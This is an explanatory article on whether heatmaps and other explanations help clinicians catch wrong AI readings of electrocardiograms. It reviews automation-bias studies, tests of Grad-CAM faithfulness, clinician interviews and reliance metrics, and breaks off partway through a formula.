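# Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong AI readings of the electrocardiogram?

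## Reading ECGs with a model's prediction, with and without an explanation

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph of the heart's electrical activity, recorded through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, disturbed rhythms and other conditions, and most modern machines add a computer's reading to the tracing. Researchers now train neural networks, called AI-ECG models, to do that reading. These models predict a diagnosis or some trait of the patient but give no reasons, so developers often show an explanation next to the prediction, such as colouring on the tracing or a few lines of text. The doctor still makes the final decision, so it matters whether doctors notice when the model is wrong and whether the explanation helps them notice.

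### What the tracing shows

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest and lasts about ten seconds. The machine combines the electrodes' signals into 12 leads, each showing the same heartbeats from a different angle. Six leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) cover a vertical plane through the body, and six (V1 to V6) cover a horizontal one. Damage to one wall of the heart tends to show in the leads that face it, so a reader compares the leads with one another as well as examining the shape of the waves in each.

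Every normal heartbeat produces the same series of deflections on an ECG. As Cascino and Shea explain in *Electrocardiography*, the small P wave marks the activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, activate. The ST segment, which is normally flat, comes next, followed by the T wave as the ventricles recover. When a blocked artery starves heart muscle of blood, the ST segment can rise above the baseline. Emergency doctors look for this ST elevation early when a patient has chest pain, but it has many other causes. Cascino and Shea list pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), thickened heart muscle, high potassium and hypothermia, among others.

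Clinicians often misread ECGs. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which the median accuracy was 42% for medical students and 74.9% for cardiologists. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, the first readings of three physicians matched on only 71% of tracings. ECG experiments therefore often use the consensus of a small panel as the correct answer, and some of the errors they count are really differences of opinion.

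### From rules to neural networks

Older ECG software finds the waves, measures their heights and the intervals between them, and compares the results with fixed thresholds. For example, it reports first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay in conduction between the chambers, if the interval from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex exceeds 0.20 seconds, which a doctor can check with a ruler.

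The mistakes of such programs can often be traced to a cause, too. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, show a tracing on which the software reported atrial flutter, a fast, regular rhythm of the atria. The patient had moved their left leg, and the program classified the resulting wobble as flutter waves. Lead I, which measures the voltage between the arms, had no wobble, so a reader who checked it could have caught the error.

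An AI-ECG model takes in the recorded voltages, typically hundreds of samples per second for each lead, or tens of thousands of numbers per recording. Layers of weighted sums turn these into a score between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores fit the known diagnoses in a large archive of tracings. Nobody writes a rule about the ST segment, so there is no rule to inspect afterwards. Models trained this way can also predict traits that doctors do not ordinarily read from a tracing, which leaves doctors little to check those predictions against. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, mention the patient's "heart age" and atrial fibrillation that is absent during the recording.

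### One patient, three displays

Suppose a 30-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sharp chest pain. His ECG shows raised ST segments in nearly every lead. He has pericarditis, but the model predicts a heart attack (infarction).

In the simplest display, the doctor sees only the tracing, which contains two clues against an infarction. The ST elevation appears in leads that face different walls of the heart, a larger area than a single artery usually supplies. The leads on the opposite side lack the ST depression that often accompanies an infarction.

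A model's prediction can be added to the ECG as a printed line, such as "infarction, 87%". This line is the advice the reader sees, whether it is right or wrong. The percentage is the model's score, and it corresponds to a real frequency (87 infarctions in 100 such cases) only if the developers have calibrated it. Printing a degree of certainty is not specific to neural networks. *SPICED-ACS Study* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019) examined the potential impact of a certainty index on the diagnosis of infarction with ST elevation.

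The third display keeps the advice and adds an explanation, which is anything meant to show why the model gave that advice. One common form is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the tracing estimated to have driven the prediction. Grad-CAM, a popular way to compute one, weights the activity in one of the network's inner layers by its gradients, which measure how strongly the score would respond to a small change in that activity. For this patient, the heatmap might colour the raised ST segments. A written explanation might read "ST elevation in II, III, aVF and V2 to V6, consistent with acute infarction".

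Both explanations would correctly identify the ST segments as high. But they are high in pericarditis too, so neither explanation gives the doctor a reason to prefer the wrong diagnosis to the right one. (A heatmap can also mark the wrong part of the tracing, which is a separate problem.) A careful doctor might follow the colour to the ST segments, notice how many leads it covers and reject the advice, while a hurried one might see the colour on a classic sign of infarction and feel surer of the diagnosis. The display alone doesn't show which reaction is more common.

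### What a reader study measures

Researchers usually test whether explanations help with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different display conditions. To isolate the effect of an explanation, the experimenter needs an unexplained condition that shows the same advice without the explanation, because a comparison with the ECG alone would mix the effects of the two. In some studies, called human-first, readers commit to an answer before they see the advice and may then revise it, while in AI-first studies they see the advice from the start. Many experimenters use simulated AI, which is advice they write or choose themselves and present as a model's output, so they can control how often it is wrong.

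Several similar-sounding outcomes need separate definitions. Agreement is how often the reader's final answer matches the advice, whether or not the advice is right. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Error detection is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the reader still ends with the right answer. Trust is the reader's own rating of the system, which can differ from how much they rely on it. For example, a doctor can give a system a middling rating but still follow its advice all day because the clinic is full.

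People who build explanations reasonably hope that they will help readers catch the model's errors and stop rejecting its good advice. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive will lead readers to accept more of the good advice but also to catch fewer errors.

Average accuracy can rise even when readers catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model reads 90 of 100 tracings correctly. Without explanations, a reader wrongly rejects 10 of the 90 correct readings and catches 5 of the 10 errors, so she gets 85 tracings right. With explanations, she accepts every reading, so her agreement with the model rises to 100% and her accuracy to 90%, but she catches none of the errors. If a trial reported only accuracy, this would look like a success. To help her both accept correct readings and catch wrong ones, the explanation has to look different to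 her when the model is wrong, or at least prompt her to check something she would otherwise have skipped.

### Wrong computer readings before deep learning

Doctors were accepting wrong computer readings of ECGs well before they saw a neural network's output. The older studies compare how doctors read ECGs with and without computer advice, so they cannot test whether explanations help, but they do show the size of the problem that explanations would need to fix.

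Lindow and colleagues summarise two early experiments. In 1995, Hillson and colleagues gave primary care physicians simulated cases, two of which included an incorrect computer reading of the rhythm. One error was corrected by 24% of the physicians and the other by 10%. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues had internal medicine residents read equally difficult sets of tracings with and without the computer's interpretation. The interpretation raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68% when it was right and lowered it from 57% to 48% when it was wrong.

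*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues) reports the most detailed experiment, run at University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. Fifteen junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties each read 100 tracings three times, at four-week intervals: once with no proposed diagnosis, once with a single proposal, and once with four proposals, exactly one of which was right. The experimenters deliberately made half of the single proposals wrong. The experiment produced 9,000 readings, apparently the same ones that Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Automation bias in medicine*.

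Bond and colleagues report that accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" for cardiology fellows and other fellows, respectively, when the advice was incorrect. A talk on the study, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, gives the underlying figures. Cardiology fellows were correct in 84.86% of readings with correct advice and 41.66% with incorrect advice. For the other fellows, the figures were 86.38% and 27.43%. Each drop is the difference between a group's two figures, so it combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of incorrect advice and doesn't measure the loss compared with reading alone.

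Novotny and colleagues found that wrong proposals significantly reduced performance compared with reading alone. In their regression, the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no proposal as with a wrong one, and 10.87 times as high with a right proposal as with a wrong one. These odds correspond to an accuracy of about 35% with wrong advice, a little over 40% with none, and 86% with right advice. The percentages are approximate because the regression adjusts for experience and confidence. Most of the gap between right and wrong advice seems to come from fellows who did not know the answer and were given it.

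In the same data, readers who rejected wrong advice did not always reach the correct diagnosis. When the proposal was wrong, cardiology fellows agreed with it in 30.7% of cases and gave the correct diagnosis in about 42%. In the remaining quarter or so, they rejected the proposal but did not give a fully correct answer, sometimes because of only a minor detail. A warning that the advice was wrong would not have been enough in these cases, because the fellows also needed help interpreting the tracing.

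Fellows from other specialties agreed with wrong proposals more often, at 42.3%, but Novotny and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and there were only 15 fellows in each group. Bond and colleagues may well be right to conclude that less expert physicians are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. The fellows seemed to sense a problem with wrong proposals, because they were slightly less confident when the proposal was wrong, even if they answered correctly. But their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy throughout, and a worse one when the advice was wrong.

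Studies that do not separate right from wrong advice can make the advice look much more helpful. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, tested 892 participants, from nurses to cardiology trainees, and found that with the computer's report, accuracy improved by 15.1% and participants took 52 seconds less per tracing. But the aided round came second and used the same 30 tracings, so some of the gain may be due to practice. The average could also hide a decline in how often participants caught the computer's errors.

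An erroneous computer report can affect treatment decisions even when it doesn't measurably change how doctors read the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a short case and one ECG. Some also received an erroneous computer report of acute ischemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), while others received no report. The report made no significant difference to how the residents read the tracing, but 30% of those who received it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who didn't. A study that measured only the diagnosis would have missed this difference. I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages, though, because the study used a single tracing.

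Records from ordinary practice show a similar pattern. Lindow and colleagues reviewed 988 tracings from Swedish primary care on which the software had reported atrial fibrillation or flutter, and found that 89 of the reports were wrong. The records included the physician's own reading in 77 of those cases, and in 36 (47%) the physician had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding, for a condition they did not have. In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time.

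Chiu and colleagues studied a far larger archive of 159,630 ECGs, which 104 physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles finalized between 2011 and 2023. Rule-based software produced all the automated reports, and the physicians changed 31.3% of them. They deleted the term "anterior infarct" (damage to the front wall of the heart) from 44.6% of the reports that mentioned it. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed the smallest share of reports, 24.7%. This fits the warning in *Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (Schläpfer and Wellens, 2017) that inexperienced doctors may accept automated diagnoses uncritically. But the rate was 41.5% among physicians with 16 to 23 years of experience and 28.4% among those with more than 36, so it did not rise steadily with experience.

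These percentages measure how often physicians edited reports, which is only loosely related to how often they caught errors. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text as a change, and they had no independent diagnosis to show whether the software or the physician was right. A junior doctor who changed little may have relied too much on the software, or may have had easier tracings. Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011 and 2012 but only 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may be the reason, and it probably is, at least in part. But the editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* raises the possibility that more accurate systems make people rely on them too much, and less vigilance would also reduce the number of edits.

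## What a clinician can check on an ECG heatmap

The doctors who accepted wrong computer readings in these older studies had the tracing in front of them, and it often contained evidence against the reading. A heatmap could help by leading them to that evidence. Suppose a model reports atrial fibrillation in a patient whose rhythm is normal. In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P waves disappear and the heartbeats come at irregular intervals. The heatmap colours the short stretch before each QRS complex. The doctor looks there, finds a small P wave in beat after beat, and overrides the model.

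She could have found the P waves unaided, but the colour makes them quicker to find and suggests which sign to test. Real maps sometimes highlight the relevant part of the trace. *MM-GradCAM* includes the map of a patient with atrial fibrillation in which much of the colour lies where a P wave would normally be. A map might also have helped with the Swedish patient whose leg movement the older software misread as flutter waves. If the colour had centred on the wobble in the trace, the reader would have had a reason to compare it with the clean lead I.

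For a doctor to catch a wrong reading in these examples, the colour has to fall on the part of the tracing that drove the prediction, she has to know what that part should look like, and it has to look different when the model is wrong. She also has to trust her own reading over the model's.

### How Grad-CAM colours a tracing

Many ECG heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016) and designed for photographs. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Prehospital STEMI Detection from 12-Lead ECG*, by An, Gregg and colleagues, for instance, applies it to a model for detecting infarction with ST elevation before the patient reaches hospital.

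The method works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the tracing. Each filter produces a strip of numbers, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the strips from earlier ones, so their patterns are more complex. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and asks how much each one contributes to the score for a chosen diagnosis:

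$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here *c* is the diagnosis, and *A^k* is the *k*-th feature map. The weight *α* is the average gradient of the diagnosis's score with respect to the values in that feature map, so it is large if raising those values would raise the score. The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results position by position, and uses ReLU to set every negative total to zero. The software then stretches the resulting strip to the length of the tracing and turns the numbers into colours.

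In a made-up example, a heartbeat is divided into five stretches. One feature map has the values 0, 0, 4, 1, 0 and a weight of 0.5, and another has the values 0, 3, 0, 0, 1 and a weight of −0.2. Their weighted sum is 0, −0.6, 2, 0.5, −0.2. ReLU changes the negative values to 0, which leaves 0, 0, 2, 0.5, 0, so the heatmap shows the third stretch in red, the fourth with a faint tint and the rest blank.

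The second stretch in this example counted against the diagnosis, but it appears blank on the map, just like a stretch that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues designed the maps this way because they wanted to locate the object that the network had named, and without ReLU the maps sometimes spread beyond it. This design makes errors harder to find because the reader can't see which parts of the tracing lowered the score.

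Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the input, only 14 by 14 in the photograph networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. In an ECG model studied by Storås and colleagues, that layer had just five positions for a ten-second recording. If each position covers an equal share, one block of colour spans two seconds, or about two heartbeats. The researchers moved back one layer to get a usable map. If a network's filters slide along time only and take in all the leads at once, the feature maps have no separate rows for the leads, so Grad-CAM can show when something mattered but not in which lead.

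Selvaraju and colleagues tested their maps on untrained users, who could use them to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when the two made identical predictions. This is encouraging for a developer choosing between networks, but a clinician has one model and one tracing, and needs to know whether this particular prediction is wrong.

### Does the colour reflect the model?

A heatmap can look sensible even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods produced maps that depended neither on the model nor on the data it had learned from. They compare such methods to edge detection, which outlines objects in an image without any training. An outline of the heart on an X-ray looks like an explanation because a doctor would look at the heart anyway. An ECG also has obvious landmarks,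 and a method that simply highlighted tall, steep waves would colour every QRS complex.

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest check of this kind on ECGs. They used 873,710 tracings from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht, each condensed into a "median beat", a representative heartbeat with most of the noise removed. They trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, and computed maps with 12 attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed. The networks' area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averaged more than 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random tracing with the diagnosis above a random one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

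The researchers first compared the methods on the same network and the same tracing. Closely related methods sometimes agreed, but correlations between families of methods were consistently low, and Grad-CAM resembled almost none of the others. Arends and colleagues point out that the methods measure different quantities, so the disagreement doesn't prove any of them wrong. But the colour a doctor sees depends heavily on which method the developer chose.

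Next, they compared maps from networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation was 0.52, ranging from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM, to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the tracing. Grad-CAM varied most from case to case. Some of the differences between networks may be genuine, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, and faithful maps should then differ too. It would still be awkward for a hospital if the colours moved after a routine retraining while the diagnoses stayed the same.

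The researchers randomized the weights of one atrial fibrillation model layer by layer to test whether the maps depended on what the model had learned. Most maps, including Grad-CAM's, soon lost all resemblance to the originals. Maps from SmoothGrad and two other methods still partly resembled the originals even after every layer was random.

The last experiment is the most relevant to a reader who wants to check the coloured segment. Arends and colleagues overwrote the parts of each beat that a method ranked as most important, 1% at a time up to 30%, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus some noise. If the ranking is right, the network's performance should drop quickly. AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's ranking and to between 0.65 and 0.75 with most other methods, but it was still 0.92 with Grad-CAM's. The networks could still make the diagnosis without the 30%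 of the beat that Grad-CAM marked most strongly.

The red part of a Grad-CAM map may mark a section of the ECG that barely affected the network's prediction. A doctor who relies on it could reject a correct prediction because the colour falls on an unremarkable stretch of baseline, or accept a wrong one because the colour falls on a plausible wave when the score came from noise elsewhere. Switching to SmoothGrad wouldn't solve the problem. It found the points that affected the prediction, but it also kept some of its pattern when the network's weights were random.

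The 0.92 should be interpreted cautiously, however. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that such perturbation tests depend on design choices, including the size of the altered patches and what replaces them. Grad-CAM colours a few broad blocks, whereas SmoothGrad can pick out single points throughout the beat. Adding noise at scattered points may damage a tracing more than losing those points alone would. Arends and colleagues also used one-dimensional filters, so Grad-CAM probably had to colour all eight input leads the same way, which would put it at a disadvantage. The nine diagnoses did not include infarction.

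Other ECG studies have reported more favorable results for heatmaps. Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, report that their network had learned features similar to diagnostic criteria. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) found that gradient-based maps marked parts of the waveform that fit clinical reasoning, although they varied between samples, while two other techniques produced cluttered displays. A map that fits clinical reasoning may not reflect the model, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) scores these properties separately, using a pointing game to test where a map peaks and a degradation score to test how the prediction changes when the highlighted parts are altered.

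The best counterexample to the Utrecht results is *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, which used Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Removing the 20% of the signal ranked most important cut the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random ranking. The maps also degraded when the researchers randomized the model's weights, as they should if they reflect what it learned. So some maps do show what some models use. About 61% of the importance fell on the QRS complex and less than 5% on the baseline, but the researchers calculated these shares only from correctly classified tracings. A doctor needs the map most when the model is wrong and may have relied on something odd.

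### Colour in leads the clinician would not choose

*Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps on 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, using a network that detects infarctions caused by a blocked artery. Three clinicians first judged each ECG without a heatmap, and together they were about as accurate as the network. They then viewed the heatmaps and gave ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. The maps scored 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness in identifying or ruling out an infarction. The clinicians rated their confidence in the model's predictions higher, at 1.71.

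The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasized leads I and aVL, even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues suspect this is partly because some of the network's layers combine information across all 12 leads. The colour may have been reasonable in some patients, since leads I and aVL lie roughly opposite the lower wall of the heart and often show ST depression when that wall infarcts. A clinician who sees colour on aVL and a raised ST segment in lead III can't tell from the map whether the network used ST depression in aVL or missed the elevation in lead III.

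An odd-looking map helps a doctor catch errors only if it is more common when the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misreads 10 tracings out of 100. The map looks odd on 8 of those 10, and also on 45 of the 90 that the model reads correctly. A doctor who overrode the model every time the map looked odd would catch 8 errors but reject 45 correct readings. She would soon, and reasonably, learn to ignore odd maps. Riek and colleagues' abstract doesn't break down the ratings by whether the prediction was right, so the real proportions are unknown.

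The gap between 0.66 and 1.71 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The clinicians had already read each ECG, so they could compare the model's prediction with their own reading. Frequent agreement would raise their confidence in the model whatever its heatmaps showed.

### Predictions with nothing to compare

The doctor in the atrial fibrillation example knew what a missing P wave means, but doctors have no such rule for many of the newer predictions. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, argues that interpretability is particularly important for conditions that doctors don't traditionally diagnose from an ECG, such as pulmonary hypertension or a weak pumping function. That is probably true, but these are also the conditions for which doctors have the least to check a heatmap against.

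Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, tried this with an extreme case, the patient's sex, which doctors can't ordinarily read from a tracing. Neural networks can do it fairly well, and the one in this study was right for 74% of test tracings. The researchers made 919 Grad-CAM maps. Two practising physicians, who did not know the patients' sex, independently examined a selection of these maps from the normal ECGs the model was most certain about.

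Neither physician could find a feature of the waveform that consistently matched the colour. They had expected the map to mark the same part of every QRS complex, because that is how they read a tracing themselves, but most of the maps didn't. Maps for women were also mostly dark blue, the colour for low importance. The physicians guessed that the network had learned patterns typical of men and classified a tracing as female when it found none, which would leave very little to highlight. A map drawn for the infarction score could look much the same when the model missed an infarction. The reader would see almost no highlighting, so the map wouldn't direct her to the sign the model had overlooked.

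The earlier paper *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, which also used a form of Grad-CAM, reported that the downslope of the R wave (the tall upward spike of the QRS complex) is crucial for telling the sexes apart. Storås and colleagues did not see this consistently in their maps. They suggest that their ten-second recordings may have spread the colour over many beats, and that a single median beat might have worked better. Nobody can say which set of maps is closer to the truth, because there is no accepted criterion for sex on an ECG.

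The physicians found the maps puzzling and had less confidence in the network after seeing them. The extra doubt was misplaced for these cases, because the network had classified all the tracings correctly. A general loss of confidence makes a reader reject more correct predictions as well as more wrong ones. The study also had only two physicians, neither described as a cardiologist, and they looked at a task that no clinic would use. At the end, they asked for the predicted probabilities and information about the patients in the dataset, which seems sensible.

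### The right segment under the wrong diagnosis

Suppose the map is faithful, the colour is in the expected leads and the doctor knows the criteria. A healthy 25-year-old man has chest pain after a weekend of moving furniture. His ST segments are slightly above the baseline in leads V2 and V3, as they are in many young men. The model reports an infarction, and the heatmap colours the ST segments in V2 and V3.

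The doctor goes through the same steps as before. She looks at the coloured ST segments and sees that they are raised, as she would expect in an infarction. She therefore has no reason to override the model, and she may well feel that she has now checked the prediction.

ST elevation alone doesn't establish an infarction, as with the pericarditis patient. Arends and colleagues give these same two leads as an example, where ST elevation becomes relevant to the diagnosis in combination with other signs. These include reciprocal changes (ST depression in opposite leads, which the pericarditis patient also lacked) and Q waves (early downward deflections that dead muscle can leave in the QRS complex). To reject the prediction, the doctor has to check for those signs and find them missing. She could also compare an old tracing, or record a new one after ten minutes and look for changes. The colour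 doesn't prompt any of these checks. If the flat ST segments in the other leads lowered the model's score, Grad-CAM would have blanked them out.

A man with a real infarction of the front wall could have the same two segments coloured in the same way. Even a perfectly accurate map of what drove the score would then look alike in both men, so improving the method wouldn't help. Selvaraju and colleagues count it as a strength of Grad-CAM that it shows reasonable explanations for seemingly unreasonable predictions. This can help a developer fix the model, but a reasonable explanation of a wrong prediction can mislead a doctor in a hurry.

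More detailed explanations would not necessarily solve the doctor's problem. Arends and colleagues propose six levels of explanation. A prediction with no explanation is at the first level, and a heatmap is at the second because it only gives a location. Colour on a T wave, for example, could refer to its height, its shape or the length of the interval that it ends. At the third level, software shows how a change in the tracing would alter the prediction. For this patient, it might lower the ST segments on screen and show the infarction score falling. This would confirm that the model relied on the ST segments, but not that they indicate an infarction. The fourth level gives the feature its clinical name, "ST-segment elevation in V2", which the doctor already knew.

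The level above that is more promising because it explains why the feature supports the diagnosis. If the display listed ST elevation *with reciprocal changes* as the reason for diagnosing an infarction, she could discover the error by finding no reciprocal changes on this tracing, but she would still have to look for them.

### What clinicians say they want

For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians, from junior doctors to consultants, about computer readings of ECGs. Most distrusted the software they had, and several had learned in training to ignore it. Even so, a wrong reading can still do harm. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a tracing was labelled "STEMI" (infarction with ST elevation) and they could not see the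 infarction at all. A heatmap might have helped by showing where to look, but it might equally have highlighted a borderline segment and made the label harder to dismiss.

When asked about future AI, most of the clinicians cared more about accuracy than about how the system reached its answer. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because there was already too much to deal with. The researchers showed them tracings that a rule-based program had coloured according to the length of the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. The clinicians still found these pictures helpful, and seemed not to mind much how the software had produced them. Unlike a heatmap's colours, these correspond to a measurement that a doctor can repeat.

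One anaesthetist said that seeing part of the tracing highlighted "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". In the case of the 25-year-old, the colour would make the false reading of infarction more convincing without adding any evidence for it. Another clinician worried that highlighting one area would lead people to neglect another. The group disagreed about whether software should highlight abnormalities or name conditions. Those who preferred abnormalities wanted more room for their own judgement. The example supports them, because the tracing did show ST elevation in V2 and V3, even though the diagnosis of infarction was wrong.

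For *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine people at a Brazilian telemedicine company, including four technicians who record ECGs, about a model that flags unreadable ECGs and heatmaps that explain the flags. All nine found the maps useful. The task suits a heatmap well, because a technician can see the noise under the colour, reattach the electrode and record again while the patient is still there. But the model caught fewer than half of the bad recordings in testing, and the maps don't help with those it misses. Some interviewees also worried about doctors leaving the work to the AI. The paper describes the design of a planned long-term study of how the maps affect the technicians' work, but reports no results from it.

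The most favourable figures come from *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026). Eleven of 12 cardiologists agreed that the system's explanatory reports increased their trust in its predictions, and nine would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The model classified heartbeats from 40 measured features, such as the width of the QRS complex, and wasn't a neural network. A technique called SHAP calculated how much each feature had contributed, and a language model wrote this up in a few sentences, with no heatmap. One report attributed a diagnosis of an extra beat from the ventricles to a QRS width of 162 milliseconds, which a cardiologist can check directly.

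The survey, which Khalid and colleagues call formative, can't show that the reports help anyone catch an error. They print two examples, a normal beat and an extra beat, both with correct predictions, and describe no deliberately wrong ones. The survey didn't test whether the added trust extends to wrong predictions, where it would do harm.

The survey also didn't ask the cardiologists to rate the same predictions without the reports, so their answers are their own estimates of how the reports affected them, which people don't judge reliably. They might have been just as willing to use the system if it had shown only the diagnosis and a good accuracy figure, which is roughly what many of the UK clinicians asked for. Ratings can also differ from what doctors do in practice.

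Clinicians' final diagnoses would be better evidence of whether heatmaps help. If readers catch 30 of 100 wrong predictions without heatmaps and 40 with them, the heatmaps help, even if everyone dislikes them. Riek and colleagues had most of what this test requires: a model that makes real mistakes, 100 tracings, and clinicians who gave their own reading first. They would also have needed some clinicians to read the tracings again after seeing the prediction alone, and others to read them again after seeing the prediction with its heatmap.

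## Measuring whether an explanation helps readers catch a wrong prediction

Clinicians' overall accuracy can rise even when they catch fewer wrong predictions, so researchers who run the test that Riek and colleagues nearly ran cannot judge the heatmaps by overall accuracy alone. They also need to look at results for right and wrong predictions separately and, if possible, know how each clinician read the electrocardiogram before seeing the prediction.

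### Eight ways a reading can go

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) named each combination in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, which reports their experiments on ECGs and knee scans. The table lists the combinations with invented counts for 100 readings without explanations and 100 with explanations. In this example, the only possible answers are infarction and no infarction.

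| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 45 | 45 |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 10 | 15 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 15 | 10 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 15 | 13 |
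| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 5 | 7 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 9 | 9 |

"Beneficial" means the final answer is right, and "detrimental" means it is wrong. "Over-reliance" here means switching from one's own answer to the model's, even when the model is right, so "beneficial over-reliance" means accepting a correction. "Self-reliance" means keeping one's own answer against the model's advice, and "under-reliance" is the odd case of abandoning an answer that the model had confirmed. Overreliance in the ordinary sense of following wrong advice covers both the detrimental over-reliance and detrimental reliance rows.

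Two ratios matter most for judging an explanation:

$$\text{relative beneficial distrust} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{relative beneficial over-trust} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

In the invented data, readers without explanations kept 15 of the 20 right answers that the model contradicted, so their relative beneficial distrust was 75%. With explanations, they kept 13, or 65%. They also accepted more of the model's corrections, 15 of 25 instead of 10, which raised their relative beneficial over-trust from 40% to 60%.

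Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call the same two quantities relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. They insist on recording the reader's first answer because a reader who gives the correct final answer after correct advice may have been persuaded by the advice or may have known already. In the table, readers without explanations gave the correct final answer in 55 of the 70 cases with correct advice, but in 45 of those 55 their first answer was already correct.

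For the same reason, Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that nobody can infer reliance when the two agree. But a real ECG has dozens of possible diagnoses, so a reader and a model can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose the patient has pericarditis, the doctor first writes "normal variant" and the model predicts an infarction. The explanation prompts her to count the leads with ST elevation, and she changes her answer to pericarditis. The explanation has helped her avoid the model's error, but relative beneficial distrust excludes the case because her first answer was wrong.

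Error detection covers every case with wrong advice, so it includes this too. In the table, error detection falls from 16 of 30 to 14 of 30. A study should report it along with the two ratios, which show whether a change came from readers keeping right answers or finding new ones.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured this. Ten looked only at the advice and the final answer, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used Cabitza and colleagues' full set of patterns. Rates of "over-reliance" in different papers may therefore have different denominators.

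### How accuracy can rise while error detection falls

In the table, accuracy rises from 71% to 74% with explanations. Readers gave five more correct answers when the advice was right and two fewer when it was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the advice was right more often than it was wrong.

The same arithmetic works for any two-choice task. Let *p* be the share of cases with right advice, *a* the share of right advice that readers accept, and *b* the share of wrong advice that they accept. A reader ends up right by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice:

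$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

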